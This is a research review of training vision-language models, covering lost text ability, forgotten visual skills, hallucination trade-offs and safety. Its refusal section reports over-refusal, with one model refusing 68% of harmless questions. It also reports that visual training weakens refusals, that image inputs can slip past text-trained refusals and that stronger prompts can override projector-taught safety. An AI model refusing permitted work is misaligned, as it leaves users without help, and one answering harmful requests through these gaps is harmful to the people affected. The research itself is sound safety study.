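The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that contain an image, because new visual tokens can change how a frozen language model answers, as well as what it recognizes. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained projectors of about 50 million weights for frozen language models on answers that contained no written reasoning. With such a projector, Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning for only 19% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, even with its reasoning mode switched on.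 Reinforcement learning on the projector reversed much of this effect, and accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.9%.

### Text ability after retraining

*VILA* measured how much general knowledge Llama-2-7B lost when visual training updated its weights. The text score is accuracy on MMLU, and the visual score is the average of the four tests in VILA's freezing experiment.

| Visual pretraining data | Instruction tuning | MMLU | Visual score |
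|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 46.0% | – |
| Images with short captions | images | 28.8% | 51.1 |
| Web pages with images | images | 40.7% | 68.7 |
| None | text only | 51.2% | – |
| Web pages with images | images and text only | 51.4% | 71.0 |

Short captions caused the largest loss, probably because they are very different from the text the language model first learned from. Adding 1 million text-only instructions to the last stage removed the loss. The fair baseline is a Llama-2 trained on the same text instructions, which scored 51.2%. The visual score also rose, perhaps because the model got better at following instructions.

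*NVLM* (2024) reports a similar result for much larger models. With high-quality text in the instruction data, Nvidia's models did better on text-only tests than the language models they started from. Two other open models, LLaVA-OneVision 72B and InternVL2-76B, lost text ability during visual training.

Mixing in text has drawbacks. Adding the million instructions to LLaVA-1.5's second stage would increase its computation by about 40% if each instruction had 200 tokens. *VILA* notes that the language model's original training text, a natural choice for the mix, is usually proprietary, even for open models. Developers also have to test each ability they want to keep, since a recovered MMLU score doesn't show that the model can still do math or write code.

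Fine-tuning on image data with a lot of language in it does little to preserve a model's language ability. *LinguDistill* (2026) reports that a small model, nanoVLM, lost language ability during fine-tuning, while its scores on documents and general visual questions barely changed. Restricting the training to language-heavy sources improved its score on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, by only 0.9% and lowered its ScienceQA score by 1.9%.

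The damage also depends on the language model and the task. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024), all the LLaVA models tested did worse than their original language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while some commonsense reasoning scores improved. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of visual data. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) also found that text-only math scores fell after reinforcement learning with images, while general knowledge scores rose.

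Retraining a model to use images better can leave its text ability intact. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) reports changes of less than 0.2 points on MMLU and GSM8K after such training, within the variation between runs. Visual training can even improve text ability. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), vision-language models beat their original language models on spatial reasoning without images. Freezing the language model prevents both this gain and any loss of text ability.

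### New and old visual skills

The guarantee for text-only questions doesn't extend to questions about images. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested how well LLaVA-OneVision keeps its old visual skills while learning new ones. They trained it on five tasks in succession: identifying birds, counting, answering questions about medical images, reading text and reading clocks. Each run used the same data but trained a different part of the model. The middle column gives the average gain across the five tasks, each measured right after training on it, and the last column gives the change on eight other visual tests after training on all five tasks.

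| Trained part | Gain on new tasks | Change on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Projector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| All parts | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Attention matrices in the language model | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| First two of three matrices in each feed-forward module | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Training only the projector did little damage, but it also taught the model very little. The model lost 0.6 points on the other tests for every point it gained, almost as much as the 0.7 points it lost when training the whole language model. Training only the attention matrices did less damage and taught the model more. Freezing the language model is therefore not the only way to protect visual skills, and it protects them poorly if training changes the image encoder.

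Much of the forgetting seems to be a change in how the model tends to answer. After training on counting, the version with retrained feed-forward modules described one picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". Across training steps and methods, number words became more probable in captions as scores on the other tests fell, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the rise and the fall. Some lost skills also returned when training moved on to the next task, so the earlier training can't have erased them.

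Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models, this time training the encoder and projector together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 12.1 points on the new tasks and lost 6.2 on the other tests, while LLaVA-NeXT gained 0.1 and lost 13.4. When they trained the attention matrices instead, Qwen gained 16.1 points on the new tasks and improved slightly on the other tests, while LLaVA-NeXT gained 28.3 and lost 7.7.

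Training against hallucination would probably cause smaller losses than these, because it usually uses less data and a wider range of images than five narrow tasks with 108,000 examples. Sarker and colleagues found that INFUSE, which uses only 2,000 examples, improved all three of their models by 0.4 to 0.8 points on VQAv2 and TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. They did not test text-only ability.

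### Refusing harmful requests

Visual training can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed unsafe text and images from LLaVA's training data, then used the rest to train a model, updating its language model, Llama-2-Chat-7B. They also tried adding safety examples, either mixed into the visual instructions or in a later training stage.

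| Model | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| After visual training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety training afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

The original model refused too many requests, including harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Some of the drop in refusals is therefore an improvement, but harmful answers to text prompts rose fivefold.

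Separate safety training brought back the excessive refusals. The model's average score on three visual tests also fell from 64.3% to 42.3%, almost entirely because its MME score dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing on MME's yes/no questions would score about 50%, so the model probably stopped giving a plain "yes" or "no". Averaging this model's weights with those of a model trained further on visual conversations kept most of the safety and visual ability.

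Freezing the whole language model would keep its text-only refusals unchanged. Lee, Kim and colleagues froze only layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals. This reduced harmful answers to text prompts but helped only modestly with images. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that safety declines more when training changes a larger share of the weights.

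A frozen language model may still respond unsafely to images, because its refusal training covered only words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.02 between the average visual token and the average text token at the input of GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion weights. A frozen model may therefore fail to refuse a harmful request in a picture, even though it would refuse the same request in writing. Pixels can also vary almost continuously, which gives attackers many small changes to try.

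Besides freezing the language model, Meta included safety examples in its vision models' training data and released Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, a separate model that checks prompts containing images and the answers to those prompts.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues point out that any behavior taught through the projector, including safety behavior, works like an instruction in the prompt, so a stronger instruction can override it. This may apply to hallucination too. A projector that makes the model cautious about absent objects might not help much when a user insists that there is a remote on the couch.

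### Reasoning and detail with a frozen language model

A frozen language model can use its existing reasoning on images. With a trained projector, GLM-5.2 answered 56.8% of MMMU-Pro's questions correctly, compared with 42.3% without the images. Among frozen Qwen3 models with the same encoder and training recipe, accuracy rose from 31.9% at 4 billion weights to 45.3% at 14 billion, then leveled off. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) likewise found that visual reasoning comes mainly from training on text, while perception depends more on visual instruction tuning. Freezing should therefore limit perception more than reasoning.

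The results on BLINK, a set of 14 visual tasks, fit this expectation. On tasks with a single image, GLM-5.2 scored 50.9% with the image and 41.7% without it. The image raised accuracy by 24 points on spatial relations but by only 4 on locating objects, and it lowered accuracy by 14 points on comparing the brightness of two surfaces.

When given several images, the model scored 39.6%, compared with 37.8% without images, and 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues had trained the projector only on single images, so the training data may explain these weak results more than the frozen language model does.

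They then trained the projector further on individual skills, with about 1,000 examples for most of them:

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matching points between images | 26.2% | 56.4% |
| Judging visual similarity | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| Comparing art styles | 53.8% | 76.9% |
| Locating objects | 47.5% | 63.1% |
| Counting | 40.0% | 45.8% |

The average on the other 13 tasks never fell by more than 0.2 points. GLM-5.2's gain was much larger than the 2.3-point gain from projector training on LLaVA-OneVision, whose projector had already been trained extensively with its language model, which may have left less to improve. Part of GLM-5.2's gain may also come from learning the test format, which combined several images into one. No version also trained GLM-5.2 itself, so the results don't show how much performance was lost by freezing it.

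Freezing the image encoder can also limit the visual detail it captures. Meta found that encoders trained to match images with captions lose information about exact positions, so it passed on features from five earlier layers as well as the last one and kept training the encoder, which helped especially with reading text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), on a model that turns text and images into vectors for search, also reports large gains from training the encoder. It adds that a frozen text model seems to limit the understanding of images, though freezing it spares users from recomputing their stored text vectors.

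### Fewer hallucinations or fewer objects

AMBER's scores for descriptions make it possible to estimate how many real objects a model stops mentioning for each hallucination it avoids. If a share h of all mentioned objects is hallucinated, the number of hallucinated objects for every 100 real ones in the images is

coverage × h / (1 − h).

For the unchanged LLaVA-1.6-7B, coverage is 61.0% and h is 8.3%, which gives about 5.5 hallucinated objects for every 61 real ones. The estimate is approximate because AMBER averages both scores over descriptions. Applying it to the results of Sarker and colleagues, who trained all three methods on the same data, gives:

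| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Real objects mentioned, per 100 present | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.0 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 57.1 | 3.8 |
| CHiP | 55.4 | 2.2 |
| INFUSE | 68.1 | 2.2 |

DPO removed about 1.7 hallucinated objects and 3.9 real ones. CHiP removed 3.3 hallucinated objects and 5.6 real ones. The value of this trade-off depends on the user. A blind person looking for a cup may be worse off if the description omits the cup than if it invents a television, while a false detail in a medical report could be worse than a missing one. INFUSE removed as many hallucinated objects as CHiP and mentioned more real ones, though its coverage fell on Object HalBench.

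Results with a frozen language model are just as mixed. HIRE raised AMBER coverage on LLaVA-1.5-7B but lowered it on the 13B version. The evidence is weaker for training the projector alone. AdaVIB's results don't include coverage, and the comparison with LoRA, which found almost equal precision, used 3D objects instead of photographs.

On yes/no questions, recall is the equivalent of coverage. Recall fell when Obliviate trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to deny that masked objects were present. It rose when MHSA corrected the attention weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though precision dropped slightly. Part of each method's effect was to shift the balance between "yes" and "no" answers.

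### Models trained on images from the start

LLaVA and the Llama 3 vision models each began with a finished text model, which developers could freeze and later use for comparison. A natively multimodal model learns from text and images together from the start and processes both with the same weights, so it has no earlier text-only version to preserve. Some of these models also lack a separate image encoder and feed pieces of the image almost directly into the shared network, so they have no projector of the usual kind to retrain.

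The distinction is already less clear when developers train a model on text first and later update all its weights. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* traces part of such models' text-only spatial reasoning to internal structure that visual training introduced or strengthened. Developers can no longer separate these models' text ability from their training on images.

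Developers can still freeze all the weights of a natively multimodal model and train a small added module to reduce hallucination. If the module is active only when the input contains an image, text-only answers stay exactly the same, so the model keeps the text ability it had after joint training.
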